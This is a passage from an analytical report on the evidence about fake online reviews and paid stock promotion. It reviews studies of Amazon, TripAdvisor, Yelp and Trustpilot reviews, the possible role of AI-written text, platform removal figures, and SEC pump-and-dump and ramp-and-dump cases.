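### Hotels, restaurants and attacks on rivals

All of the Amazon evidence concerns promotion. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024), which uses data from the same groups, reports that the researchers saw sellers buying only positive reviews throughout the period. This is because sabotage costs more. A saboteur never gets the purchase money back, so under the cost formula a paid bad review of a rival's $25 product would cost $27.37, against $19.37 for a good review of the saboteur's own. The rival's lost customers would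 also spread out over many competing products, so few would go to the saboteur.

Hotels differ in that a traveller who rejects one may well choose the one next door. Mayzlin and colleagues compared hotels' reviews on TripAdvisor with those on Expedia, which required reviewers to have booked. They argued that independent hotels whose owners had no other hotels had the most reason to cheat. Such an owner keeps the whole gain from better reviews, while a branded chain already has a reputation, and an owner with many hotels has more to lose if someone finds out.

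The comparison works in two steps. Suppose that 12% of a hotel's TripAdvisor reviews and 9% of its Expedia reviews give one or two stars. The gap of three points may only mean that the two sites have different users. But if hotels next to a chain hotel have an average gap of three points and hotels next to an independent one have a gap of five, the extra two points look like the work of the independent neighbours. (These numbers are invented.)

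Mayzlin and colleagues found that hotels whose neighbours had a strong incentive to fake reviews got more one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, than hotels whose neighbours did not. Hotels that had a strong incentive themselves also had a larger share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor.

The sabotage finding is more convincing than the finding of extra five-star reviews. Those could appear without any faking if TripAdvisor's users like small independent hotels more than Expedia's users do. It's much harder to see why that preference would make them dislike neighboring hotels.

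*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) studied restaurant reviews using Yelp's filter, which hides reviews that its software flags as suspicious. The filter hid about 16% of restaurant reviews. Filtered five-star reviews were more common for restaurants with a weak reputation, meaning few reviews or recent bad ones, and less common for chains, which gain less from Yelp. Restaurants facing more competition were more likely to receive filtered bad reviews. Data on businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting supported the main results.

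So the sabotage turned up where reviewing needed no purchase and where a rival's loss was likely to become the attacker's gain. Generated text also saves an attacker the most on sites that are open to anyone. The studies don't show whether the effort of writing held saboteurs back, and an owner who wants to damage the restaurant across the street needs only a handful of reviews, which take an evening to write.

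### How each study decides that a review is fake

Nobody in these studies could prove that any particular review was fake. Each team used a stand-in for faking, with its own blind spots.

| Study | Sign of faking | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | The seller asked for paid reviews in a Facebook group | Sellers who recruit elsewhere, and which of a product's reviews were the paid ones |
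| Luca and Zervas | Yelp's filter hid the review | Fakes good enough to pass the filter |
| Mayzlin and colleagues | More extreme ratings on the open site than on the booking site, where owners had a reason to cheat | Any faking that all hotels do equally, which cancels out in the comparison |

The filter is the hardest of the three to interpret, because the 16% of reviews hidden on Yelp could reflect very different amounts of fraud. If 10 reviews in every 100 are fake, and the software hides seven of them along with nine honest ones, it hides 16 in all. If 25 are fake, and it hides 13 of them along with three honest ones, it also hides 16.

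Luca and Zervas mostly wanted to know which restaurants have more suspicious reviews, and the filter is good enough for that if it makes the same mistakes at every restaurant. But it might hide more honest reviews at restaurants with few reviews, because such restaurants may attract more first-time reviewers, whose accounts give the software little information. The sting data help because they don't depend on the filter.

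A filter may also catch careless fakes more easily than careful ones. Luca and Zervas found that Yelp was less likely to filter longer reviews. But on Amazon, where reviewers got a free product in return, He and colleagues found that the reviews Amazon later deleted were longer than the ones it kept and had nearly twice as many photos.

The list of products from the Facebook groups avoids this problem, since the sellers openly asked for fake reviews. But well-known brands may buy fake reviews through more private channels, and some competitors in the comparison group may have bought them too. If so, the true difference between buyers and honest sellers is larger than measured. The hotel method would not work on Amazon, because the paid reviewers there did buy the product.

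### The market in 2026

The trade outlasted the groups that the researchers watched. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers still using Facebook to offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews. Specialised websites now also arrange paid reviews by coordinating people or bots. The report covers both Amazon and Google, and includes reported cases of Canadian professional practices paying for Google reviews.

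Fake reviews can be much cheaper on sites that don't require a purchase than on Amazon. *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, Walsh's undercover investigation for the British consumer magazine *Which?*, found brokers selling reviews for as little as £4. There is no product to refund, so the price only has to cover the account, the text and the broker's profit. Even at £4, spending 44 cents to write the post would use less than a tenth of the price.

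Osborne argues that platforms may have a financial interest in leaving fake reviews up. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether this is true of Amazon, and has made no finding against the company. Sherry He and colleagues had raised the same possibility, because fake praise increases sales and Amazon takes a commission on each one. They also found that the products in their sample kept their better search positions for at least two months after the review campaigns ended, even as Amazon deleted many of the reviews. They suggested that demoting those products could make buying fake reviews unprofitable, and Osborne makes a similar recommendation. However, Amazon said it spent more than $500 million and assigned 8,000 people to fighting fraud and abuse in 2019.

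### Which numbers carry over

The gain in sales per review is the hardest figure to establish. For the products where they could estimate it, He and colleagues put the rise in sales at about four units, from 16 a week to 20. Judging by the averages for the whole sample, those products were probably getting three to six more reviews a week. If both figures are right, the paid reviewers' own purchases could explain almost all of the extra sales, and the campaigns would have lost money. But the paper's appendix describes calculating sales per day. If 16 and 20 are daily figures, the rise is 28 units a week. Subtracting the reviewers' purchases leaves four to eight genuine sales for each extra review, well above the 2.4 that the $25 product needed. Daily figures also fit such a busy market better. However, some of the extra sales will have come from adverts and price cuts.

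How long the effect lasts is clearer, and there is little reason to expect AI to change it. The increase in a product's rating fades within two to four weeks because genuine buyers try the product and review it. An attacker who wants the effect to last has to keep paying, and on Amazon most of that money goes toward the products reviewers receive.

He and colleagues collected reviews every day and compared them with those still on the site at the end. Amazon had deleted 43% of the reviews on products that bought fakes and 23% on products not observed buying them. The median time to deletion was 53 days and the mean was over 100, while the median campaign to buy reviews lasted six days.

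These numbers give a rough estimate of s, the survival share. If half of the reviews on the buying products were fake, and Amazon deleted those products' honest reviews at the same 23% rate as competitors' reviews, it must eventually have deleted 63% of the fakes. Since half of the deletions took more than 53 days, about 68% of the fakes were still up after 53 days, long after most of the campaigns had ended. The 50% survival share assumed earlier was therefore probably too low for this market, at least for fakes that were published. Nobody outside Amazon knows how many it blocked before publication. The 23% is also a shaky benchmark, because the team collected the competitors' reviews later, from August 2020 to January 2021.

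If 68% of fake reviews stay up, paying $19.37 for each one works out to about $28 per surviving review. Faster deletion would raise that figure more than higher writing costs could. In its 2020 purge, Amazon removed nearly everything the affected reviewers had posted, so it was probably judging accounts rather than wording. If so, better-written fakes from the same accounts would have been just as likely to be removed. Yelp's 16% figure is a much less reliable guide to the present, because it depends on how one company's software treated human-written reviews.

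## Field studies of AI-written reviews since 2022

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made fake reviews harder to study, because a published review carries no reliable sign of who or what wrote it. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor machines can tell generated product reviews from real ones. In the most careful field study since ChatGPT's release, Lerman and colleagues therefore look at the timing of reviews and ignore the wording. Their results point towards attacks on rivals, while a cruder count on Amazon, which relies on a commercial AI detector, found mostly praise.

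### OpenAI's announcements as an experiment

OpenAI does not time its announcements around events on Trustpilot, so if reviews there change just after it cuts prices or releases a model, and only in the category where AI text can easily be posted, AI is a plausible cause.

Lerman and colleagues collected 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews of 136,750 companies from 2023 and 2024. They compared the seven days before with the seven days after each of ten dates on which OpenAI cut a price, released a model or did both. About 2.8 million reviews fell inside those windows.

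Trustpilot marks a review as verified when it can link it to a real transaction, and 60% of the reviews had the mark. The study used these as the comparison group, assuming that they are hard to mass-produce. As in the Amazon study, the method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in verified reviews from the change in unverified ones. The full regression also controls for lasting differences between companies and for anything that affected all reviews in a given week.

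After the ten dates, the one-star share fell by 0.13 percentage points among verified reviews and rose by 0.21 points among unverified ones, an effect of 0.34 points. The five-star share of unverified reviews fell by 0.46 points relative to verified ones, and their average rating fell by 0.017 stars. The shares of two-, three- and four-star reviews did not change measurably. Verified and unverified reviews had moved in parallel during the week before each date, and the gap between them was widest three to five days after it.

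These are small changes. The windows contain roughly 560,000 unverified reviews from after the dates, and 0.34% of that is about 1,900 reviews. (This is only a rough guide, because the regression gives each company's day equal weight, whether one review came in or 200.)

The share of one-star reviews also rose, but this could reflect more one-star reviews or fewer reviews with higher ratings. If a company gets four one-star and six five-star unverified reviews in a week, 40% are one-star. One more one-star review raises the share to 45% (five of 11), and one fewer five-star review raises it to 44% (four of nine). The estimated number of one-star reviews fell very slightly, but the counts for verified and unverified reviews were already diverging before the dates, so the estimates don't reliably show whether the number rose or fell.

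Lerman and colleagues also found no detectable change in the reviews' length or similarity. They had expected AI to make reviews more alike, so they used software to turn each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close each one was to its group's average. The only evidence for AI's involvement is therefore the timing.

### New models mattered and price cuts did not

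The effect looks quite different when the ten dates are split by type. The table shows changes in unverified reviews relative to verified ones, with shares in percentage points. Statistically significant estimates are in bold.

| OpenAI's announcement | Dates | Average rating | One-star share | Five-star share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | **−0.017** | **+0.34** | **−0.46** |
| New model only | 4 | **−0.032** | **+0.70** | **−0.86** |
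| Price cut only | 4 | −0.005 | −0.02 | −0.16 |
| Both | 2 | −0.011 | +0.20 | −0.34 |

Price cuts probably didn't matter. The average review was 33 words long, or about 45 tokens. At the price OpenAI set in March 2023, $2 per million tokens, a thousand such reviews cost 9 cents, so later cuts could save an attacker very little.

Lerman and colleagues conclude that the people writing these reviews respond to better models. The four model releases, all in 2024, make that conclusion harder to believe. The shares below are averages over the seven days after each release.

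| Release | Price per million output tokens | One-star share | Five-star share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May, GPT-4o | $15.00 | +0.99 | −1.13 |
| 18 July, GPT-4o mini | $0.60 | −0.04 | −0.90 |
| 12 September, o1-mini | $12.00 | +1.03 | −0.54 |
| 18 December, GPT-4o mini realtime | $2.40 | +1.11 | −0.61 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, had cost $1.50 since January. Of the four new models, only GPT-4o mini was cheaper. It was the obvious choice for writing fake reviews in bulk, but the one-star share did not rise after its release. GPT-4o was a real improvement in writing, but o1-mini was built for step-by-step reasoning and the December model for live conversation, so writers of fake reviews had little obvious reason to wait for either.

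The seven days after the December release also ran up to Christmas Day, when late parcels may well lead to angry reviews that have nothing to do with AI. The calculation would remove the effect of a bad week only if it affected verified and unverified reviews equally. Customers with a complaint may be more likely to post unverified reviews, since businesses tend to invite satisfied customers to leave verified ones. On its own, the December change in ratings is not statistically significant.

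Lerman and colleagues also counted the days on which a company received between 20 and 99 reviews of one kind, verified or unverified, which they see as a possible sign of coordinated posting. After new models came out, such days became more common for unverified reviews, by about one in every 9,000 company-days. The same December date accounts for about three-quarters of the increase when the four single-date estimates are averaged. It is also the only one of the four dates before which verified and unverified reviews had been moving in parallel.

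The tests use data on 72,000 companies, but the result depends on four dates. In their Amazon study, He and colleagues repeated their test on dates when nothing had happened and found no effect. Repeating the Trustpilot test on randomly chosen dates would show how often a gap this large appears by chance.

### Rivals, honest customers or the filter

Lerman and colleagues think the likely culprits are companies attacking their rivals. If a platform spots fake praise, the company behind it is easy to identify because it benefits. Earlier research suggests that a bad review hurts a company more than a good one helps it. A convincing complaint also needs specific detail, so a better model may improve complaints more than generic praise. This explanation also fits older evidence from hotels, where sabotage turned up on the site that let people post reviews without booking.

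Lerman and colleagues found the strongest effects among companies with 50 to 80 reviews and among those with more than about 430. The first group makes sense as a target because an average rating based on few reviews is easy to lower. An average based on hundreds of reviews is not, but they suggest that taking even a few customers from a very large rival could be worthwhile.

Honest customers may also be using AI to write complaints. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, used word patterns across 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to estimate the AI-assisted share of the text, without judging individual complaints. For complaints from before ChatGPT, the method wrongly put that share at 1.5%. The estimate reached 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. *From Complaint Narratives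 to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites work by Sang and Bae showing that consumers increasingly draft complaints with ChatGPT.

This explanation also predicts the split between models and prices. OpenAI cut prices for developers who pay by the token. Someone typing a complaint into ChatGPT doesn't pay those prices, but may well get the new model.

One difficulty with this explanation is that AI use among the financial complainers had mostly levelled off by late 2023, before any of the four releases. Another is that a 33-word review takes much less effort than a formal complaint to a regulator, so fewer people would want help writing one. It's also not obvious that ordinary customers change their habits within five days of a release, though that's also unclear for attackers.

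Trustpilot's own filter is a third possible explanation for the rise in the one-star share. Trustpilot says that in 2024 it introduced new generative AI tools to analyse reviews, and TechInformed reports that automatic removals rose 53% that year. If the new tools were better at catching fake praise, the one-star share would have risen even if the number of complaints had not.

Lerman and colleagues raise this possibility but consider it unlikely, because platforms react more slowly than attackers and a general change in filtering would affect companies of every size. The argument about speed is fair, but the one about size is weaker. In both the smallest and the largest group, the significant change was a fall in the five-star share, by 1.2 and 0.8 points, which is what a stricter filter on praise would cause. The rise in one-star reviews was not significant in either group.

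Reviews on Trustpilot probably changed around some of the releases, but the evidence that competitors caused the change is weak. The hotel studies suggest a better test. If competitors are responsible, the extra one-star reviews should go mostly to companies with a close rival that stands to gain.

### Why the estimate is a lower bound

Lerman and colleagues call their result a lower bound on AI activity because their data exclude the fakes Trustpilot caught and their method detects only changes. If AI wrote 1% of unverified reviews in the week before a release and 1.5% in the week after, the comparison could detect half a point at most, the same as if the shares were 20% and 20.5%. It would miss a business that posts the same number of AI reviews every week. In the average rating, new praise would partly cancel new attacks.

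For the same reason, the study can't show what share of Trustpilot's reviews AI wrote. The bound of 0.34 points also holds only if AI caused all of the shift. If late parcels or a better filter caused some of it, AI's part could be smaller.

### Pangram's count on Amazon

*Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025) reports a study by Pangram, a company that sells AI detectors. Pangram ran its detector on 30,000 reviews from the first pages of 500 best-selling products, and it flagged 909 (3%) as AI-written.

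| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Five-star share | 74% | 59% |
| One-star share | 10% | 22% |
| Verified purchase | 93% | not given |

Spero takes the 93% as proof that the verified label is no longer a reliable sign of trust. But without the same figure for human-written reviews, readers can't tell whether 93% is high, low or normal for a front page. The 3% also depends on how often the detector wrongly flags human reviews. If it flagged one in 100, about 290 of the 909 would be mistakes, and if it flagged one in 1,000, about 29 would be.

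Counts of AI-written reviews can include genuine ones, so they don't measure how many reviews are fake. A policy paper by the consumer group Which? defines a fake review as one whose author had no genuine first-hand experience of the product or service. By that definition, a review that ChatGPT writes from a customer's notes about a pushchair is genuine, while one that a seller's cousin types herself is fake if she has never seen the pushchair. Spero overstates US federal law in saying that it is illegal to leave AI-generated reviews. The Federal Trade Commission's rule depends on whether the reviewer exists and had the experience described, regardless of what tool wrote the review.

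Spero accepts that some of the 909 reviews may come from well-meaning customers who were short of time or struggled to find the right words. If one honest reviewer in 33 used AI this way, that could account for all of them. By comparison, Liang and colleagues estimate that AI assistance accounted for nearly a fifth of the text in financial complaints and up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases.

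The star ratings allow a rough guess at how many of the AI-written reviews are fake. Suppose that honest customers who use AI give the same ratings as everyone else, and that every fake gives five stars. Then 37% of the AI-written reviews would have to be fake for 74% of them to have five stars. The same calculation with one-star reviews gives 55%. Fakes written by AI would therefore make up between 1.1% and 1.7% of front-page reviews. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption about honest customers. If happy buyers are more likely than angry ones to ask a chatbot for help, the true figure is lower, perhaps close to zero.

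The Amazon and Trustpilot results are compatible because Pangram measured a level at one moment, while Lerman and colleagues measured a change over a few days. If AI wrote 5% of a site's unverified reviews and three-quarters of those gave five stars, a release that added a few one-star reviews would still leave AI text mostly positive. Lerman and colleagues cite a 2023 study of restaurant reviews by Gambetti and Han, which also found that AI-written reviews were more positive than average and more common at less-visited restaurants.

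The incentives for fake reviews also differ between the sites. On Amazon, promotion costs less than sabotage. Paid praise from real accounts would carry the "Verified Purchase" label and five stars, as do most of the Amazon reviews that Pangram identified as AI-written. On Trustpilot, anyone can post an unverified complaint without buying anything.

The 3% also comes from an unusual sample, the reviews that Amazon chooses to put first for products that already sell well, so it is weak evidence about new products with few reviews. In 2025, Yelp's software filtered out nearly half a million reviews that looked machine-written, a little over 2% of all the reviews Yelp received. That share is only loosely comparable with Pangram's, which covers reviews that were still up.

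Field counts like these are still scarce. Several other recent papers study AI reviews that the researchers generated themselves. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026), for example, used a model to write hotel reviews from structured data and tested how they affected hotel recommendation software. Such studies can show how AI text would affect a platform, but not how common it is there.

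### What the platforms remove

The platforms publish much larger numbers, in millions of reviews.

| Year | Trustpilot: fakes removed | Google Maps: rule-breaking reviews blocked or removed | Amazon: suspected fakes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | over 95 | – |
| 2022 | – | 115 | – |
| 2023 | – | 170 | over 250 |
| 2024 | 4.5 | over 240 | over 275 |
| 2025 | 7.8 | over 292 | "hundreds of millions" |

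Trustpilot (2026) published its 2025 total in November. Google's latest figure is in *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Maps Blocked 240 Million Fake Reviews* lists the figures for earlier years. Amazon gave exact figures for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025.

The three columns count different things. Google's column includes any removed review that broke its rules. In 2021, more than 60,000 of the removals were related to Covid, according to Google's *How we kept information on Maps reliable in 2021*. Google's totals were also rising before ChatGPT, so a larger number in 2025 does not by itself measure AI's effect. The totals rose 21% in 2022, about 48% in 2023 and 41% in 2024, then about 22% in 2025.

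According to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026), Trustpilot removed 7.8 million of the 70 million reviews submitted in 2025, or 11%. In 2024 it removed 4.5 million of 61 million, or 7%. Removals grew by 73% while submissions grew by 15%.

The rise in Trustpilot's removals has at least two possible explanations. If Trustpilot caught half of all fakes in both years, the number of fakes rose from 9 million to 15.6 million. If there were 12 million fakes in both years, the share it caught rose from 38% to 65%. The first would be bad for shoppers and the second good, and the removal figures fit both equally well. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) reports that automated systems made 91% of the removals, but this figure doesn't measure how many fakes Trustpilot missed.

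A change in the law is a third possible explanation for the rise in removals. In April 2025 the UK began requiring businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes, which gave platforms a reason to remove more of them even if nothing else had changed. A stricter filter would also remove more genuine reviews by mistake, which would raise the total.

The share of fake reviews that stayed up is unknown. At the older removal rate of 6%, it would be 60% if 15% of submissions were fake and 80% if 30% were. At the new rate of 11%, the same calculation gives 27% or 63%. The uncertainty about how many reviews are now fake affects the estimate more than the near-doubling in removals does.

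Outsiders can measure some removals themselves. Rijo (2026), in *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days*, reports on a study of 2.7 million Google Maps reviews. The 1.95% excludes reviews that Google blocked before publication, which were the vast majority of removals in 2024 according to Google's *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy*. It may include reviews that the reviewers deleted themselves. Because it counts only reviews that disappeared, it also misses fakes that nobody suspected.

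Investigators occasionally find fake reviews that a platform's filter missed. Working undercover, Which? found a business with 4.9 stars from 974 reviews on Trustpilot, even though the site had posted a warning about the business's misleading behaviour. Accounts that had never reviewed anything else had left 91% of its five-star ratings. Trustpilot removed the suspected fakes from the businesses involved after Which? contacted it. Its removal total presumably includes these reviews, without distinguishing them from fakes that the filter caught on the first day.

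## Event studies of stock promotion and pump-and-dump schemes

False stock tips are easier to study than fake reviews, because exchanges publish share prices and trading volumes. Review sites keep their sales figures private, so economists had to use sales ranks to estimate what a fake review earned. The best evidence on stock tips comes from several hundred paid articles about small American companies, most of them published between 2011 and 2014, which were presented as independent analysis until the SEC exposed them.

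### How a pump-and-dump makes money

Suppose a company's shares cost $1 and few people trade them. An attacker buys a million over several weeks. Even slow buying pushes the price up a little, so the shares cost $1.10 on average, or $1.1 million in all. The attacker then spreads a false story, and 2,000 people put in $2,000 each. Their $4 million drives the price as high as $4, and the attacker sells the million shares along the way at an average of $2.50. Once the story stops circulating, nobody new is buying and the price falls back to $1. (These numbers are invented.)

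The attacker made $1.4 million, less the cost of the promotion. The people who bought the attacker's shares lost $1.5 million. The other $100,000 went to the shareholders who sold to the attacker at ten cents above the old price. The followers spent their remaining $1.5 million on shares from other owners and lost money to those sellers too.

The scheme only works with a thinly traded asset. The same $4 million would hardly move the price of a company with a billion dollars in daily share trading. Few professionals follow tiny companies, so there is also less chance that someone will quickly point out the story is false.

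But thin trading also leaves the attacker with few buyers. *Fake News* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2019) describes an example from an SEC lawsuit. On 25 September 2013, only about 1,100 shares in Biozone, a small drug-delivery company, were traded. At that rate, the owner of a million shares would need more than three years to sell them. The next day, a paid article praised Biozone's technology, which the SEC alleged the company had stopped developing in 2012. On 27 September, investors traded over 4.5 million shares. The promotion therefore has to bring in buyers as well as raise the price, and the studies below measure both.

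### The paid articles on Seeking Alpha

Seeking Alpha is a website where independent contributors publish stock analysis, often under pen names. A public relations firm offered one contributor, Rick Pearson, money to promote certain companies without disclosing the payment. Pearson went undercover instead, collected 111 paid articles by other writers and gave the evidence to the SEC. Kogan and colleagues added 60 articles from the SEC's investigation, for a total of 171 articles by 20 authors about 47 companies.

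The study left out another 87 articles because the companies' shares traded over the counter, meaning through dealers rather than on an exchange. Over-the-counter shares are often the most thinly traded, so the study may omit the companies where promotion worked best.

The promoters chose companies that were owned largely by small investors and followed by fewer analysts. Small private investors held 77% of the shares in companies covered by the paid articles, compared with 50% in companies covered by the same authors' ordinary articles. An average of seven analysts followed each promoted company, compared with 17 for the others.

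Much of the material came from a single promotion firm. According to the SEC's (2017) complaint against it, the firm and an affiliate used at least 14 writers to place more than 400 articles and blog posts about 11 client companies. The firm itself published at least 140 of them under at least ten invented names with invented credentials. One profile listed an MBA in finance and a degree in physics.

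Kogan and colleagues count an article as fake if a promoter secretly paid for it in order to mislead investors, and many of the writers admitted that this was the aim. But according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Files Enforcement Actions Against Multiple Defendants In “Trolling-Type” Scheme* (2017), the SEC objected to the hidden payment in its 2017 cases and did not allege that the articles misstated anything about the companies. Some of the articles may have been roughly accurate, in which case investors who bought because of them were not entirely unreasonable.

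### What the articles did to trading and prices

Kogan and colleagues compared the number of shares traded on the day of an article and the next two days with the company's usual volume over the previous six months. After allowing for company filings, press releases and the previous day's trading, they found that an article of any kind went with 37% more trading. For the smallest companies the increase was 81%, and for the largest it was 8%. ("Smallest" here means smaller than nine-tenths of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange.)

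The paid articles were associated with a further 50% increase in trading. Company size probably explains part of this, because the promoters wrote mostly about small companies, and an ordinary article about a tiny company is associated with about a third more trading than the average article (1.81 / 1.37 = 1.32). According to the paper, the SEC also probably picked cases where the market had reacted strongly, which would inflate the figure.

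Share prices of the smallest promoted companies rose for months and then fell back. The 2019 paper's introduction reports an average gain of 8% over six months and a loss of 2.5% after a year, while its detailed results show a gain of up to 13% after about 60 trading days and a loss of 5% after a year. In both versions, the pump was much slower than in the invented example. The other promoted companies, which were somewhat bigger, lost value from the start.

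None of the 47 companies was large, so the finding that large companies are unaffected comes from a different test. Kogan and colleagues used language software to look for likely fakes among about 350,000 articles on Seeking Alpha and the Motley Fool. The articles it flagged were associated with a temporary price gain of about 5% in small companies and no effect in larger ones. But in a test that included the 171 known fakes, the software caught only 17 of them and wrongly flagged one genuine article. With nine-tenths of the fakes left among the unflagged articles, a small effect on large companies could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, it would be odd for promoters to ignore large companies if promoting them worked.

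Galena Biopharma, a drug developer, had a market value of about $350 million in July 2013. Over the next seven months, at least 12 undisclosed paid articles about it appeared online, and its share price climbed from about $2 to over $7. In less than a month in January and February 2014, seven insiders sold shares worth more than $16 million. The price dropped sharply when news of the sales came out, and it was back at $2 by the time the company settled with the SEC in December 2016. Galena also issued press releases during the campaign, as promoted companies often did, so the rise can't be attributed to the articles alone.

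### Why a second study found a weaker reaction

Clarke, Chen, Du and Hu studied the same trade in *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, using Seeking Alpha articles from the SEC's April 2017 crackdown. The SEC charged 27 firms and individuals in that crackdown (SEC, *Payments for Bullish Articles on Stocks Must Be Disclosed to Investors*, 2017).

The fakes attracted far more attention than legitimate articles. Advisor Perspectives' *Does Fake News Move the Stock Market* (2018), an account of an early draft, puts the difference at about 82% more page views. Readers' comments contained no sign that they could tell the fakes apart, and Seeking Alpha's editors had only modest success. Machine-learning software did much better from the wording alone. (All of these articles were the work of human writers.)

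| | Kogan and colleagues | Clarke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trading after a fake | Rose more than after a genuine article | Rose, but less than after a genuine article |
| Price after a fake | Rose for months in the smallest companies, then fell back | Reacted less than to genuine articles |
| Could readers spot fakes? | No sign of it | No sign of it |

The two studies have similar findings about readers but different findings about the market. Their choice of comparison groups may explain much of the difference. Clarke and colleagues compared the fake articles with a control sample, which in their draft was matched to the fakes. In their basic test, Kogan and colleagues compared the fakes with everything on the sites, where most articles concern bigger companies and move trading less. The promoted companies in the draft had an average value of $41.3 million, about a thousandth of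 the average for companies with legitimate articles. Almost any article about a tiny company will seem to have a big effect when compared with articles about companies that large.

Averaging may also matter, because Kogan and colleagues found gains only in the smallest companies and losses in the rest. Pooling all the promoted companies would give an average effect close to zero.

Kogan and colleagues' estimate also seems to have come down. Austin Moss's *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News* describes a 2022 version of their paper as finding that investors react as strongly to fake news as to real news. That falls between the 50% extra trading in the 2019 draft and the weaker reaction that Clarke and colleagues found.

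Clarke and colleagues conclude that the market seems to price fake news correctly. This is some comfort to investors in general, but promotion can still work. A company with no real news can gain from an article that moves its shares half as much as real news would. Insiders who want to sell can also benefit from the extra buyers a promotion attracts, even if the price doesn't rise.

### Trading on genuine news after the scandal

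In February and March 2014, journalists exposed the scheme and Galena disclosed that the SEC was investigating. Few readers seem to have suspected anything before then. Kogan and colleagues compared how much trading followed each article, fake or genuine, in the six months before the exposure and the six months after.

*Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (2023), the published version of the study, found that trading in small companies fell by 23.5% and their price volatility by 1.3%. The 2019 draft had reported a 35% drop in trading for the smallest companies and a drop of nearly 12% for large companies, although almost every article about a large company was genuine.

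Several details support mistrust as the cause. Trading on *Wall Street Journal* and *New York Times* reports, press releases and company filings did not change. After the scandal, readers used the words "fake" and "fraud" more often in their comments, but over the whole period those words were no more common under fake articles than under genuine ones. Readers knew that fakes existed but could not identify them, so they discounted everything on the site.

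The reaction also reached the Motley Fool, which Kogan and colleagues treat as an innocent bystander. That may be slightly generous, because the SEC's 2017 complaint lists the Motley Fool's website among those that carried the promotion firm's articles, but readers in 2014 could not have known this.

All of this evidence comes from one event, and other things changed at about the same time. In the 2019 draft, trading in these companies was about 18% lower after the scandal even on days without an article. Mistrust of the site could explain only the extra drop on days with an article, which was 4% to 7.5% across all companies. The much larger figures come from small companies and those with many private investors.

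Some of the lost trades did not harm society, because some of the people who stopped trading on Seeking Alpha articles would otherwise have bought shares in a pump-and-dump. But readers also lost trust in genuine articles about obscure companies, and those companies have few other ways to reach investors.

The discount was smaller for authors with many followers and a long record, and for articles that discussed earnings, which readers can check. A scandal like this makes a trusted account more valuable, so it raises the attacker's account cost, a, while AI lowers the text cost, t.

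### Ramp-and-dump schemes in chat groups

Promoters have since moved from public websites to private chats. The Canadian Securities Administrators' *Ramp-and-dump scams surge as fraudulent "investment groups" target unsuspecting investors* (2026) describes ramp-and-dump as a variant of pump-and-dump in which fraudsters take control of a low-priced or thinly traded stock before pushing up its price. In the version the FBI (2025) describes, the fraudsters encourage members of an online investment club to buy the stock over several weeks or months, then sell their own shares.

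On 8 December 2026 the SEC charged 17 people over schemes of this kind in ten small companies, most of them based in Asia and listed in the United States. *SEC Charges Seventeen Individuals in Alleged Ramp-and-Dump Schemes* (Amyot, 2026) summarises the complaint, whose allegations no court has yet tested. According to the complaint, online adverts led investors to WhatsApp groups where strangers posed as investment professionals. They first recommended well-known shares, which members bought and quickly sold. Once this had built trust, they told members to buy and hold shares in one of the ten companies.

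Telling group members to hold helps the attacker as much as telling them to buy, because members who sold early would compete with the attacker for the same few buyers. An attacker can't use a public article to give these instructions or to set a time for everyone to act on them.

The price effect can be correspondingly large. *The Illusion of Momentum* (2026), by Robbins LLP, a law firm that represents investors, describes a class action from March 2026. The plaintiffs allege that scammers used a real registered adviser's identity, fake Facebook adverts and WhatsApp groups to sell investors a tiny company's shares. The price rose from $4 to $31, then fell 80% in a day to about $6. Investors sue over the worst cases, so this one isn't representative, but the price change was far larger than the 8% to 13% that followed the paid articles.

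FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, has seen a significant spike in complaints about fraudulent investment groups since autumn 2023 (*Social Media 'Investment Group' Imposter Scams Continue to Rise*). In July 2025 the FBI reported that complaints mentioning ramp-and-dump had risen by at least 300% since 2024. Complaints are an imperfect measure, because official warnings teach victims what to call the scam. The SEC's charges against the 17 were part of a series that covered 26 individuals and eight entities (Newsfile, *SEC Charges 26 Individuals and 8 Foreign and U.S.-based Entities*, 2026).

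The SEC estimates that investors in the ten companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars and that illicit profits were in the millions. Buyers' losses in a pump-and-dump go to whoever sold to them at the high price, so if both estimates are right, most of the money went to sellers whose profits the SEC has not counted. These sellers could be other members of the schemes or shareholders who happened to sell at the right time.

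In these cases, AI appears mainly as a lure for investors. In September 2026 the SEC brought a case over fake AI stock trading schemes in which hundreds of small investors lost more than $15 million, according to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026). Those victims gave their money to the fraudsters, so the fraud was simpler than a ramp-and-dump. Amyot's account of the December complaint does not mention AI.

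AI seems most useful to these schemes for impersonation, but fraudsters also impersonate people and firms without it. An SEC alert about group chats cites the indictment of a Hong Kong businessman for filing false adviser registrations for sham firms in a ramp-and-dump. Hong Kong's regulator warned in February 2026 about scammers who pose as well-known stock commentators, as Chmiel (2026) reports in *Fake Investment Gurus Strike Again, Lure Victims Into Manipulated Trades, SFC Warns*.

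The alleged schemes began by October 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. That timing is equally consistent with AI and with other explanations, such as a growing supply of tiny foreign companies on American exchanges, and no one has separated their effects.

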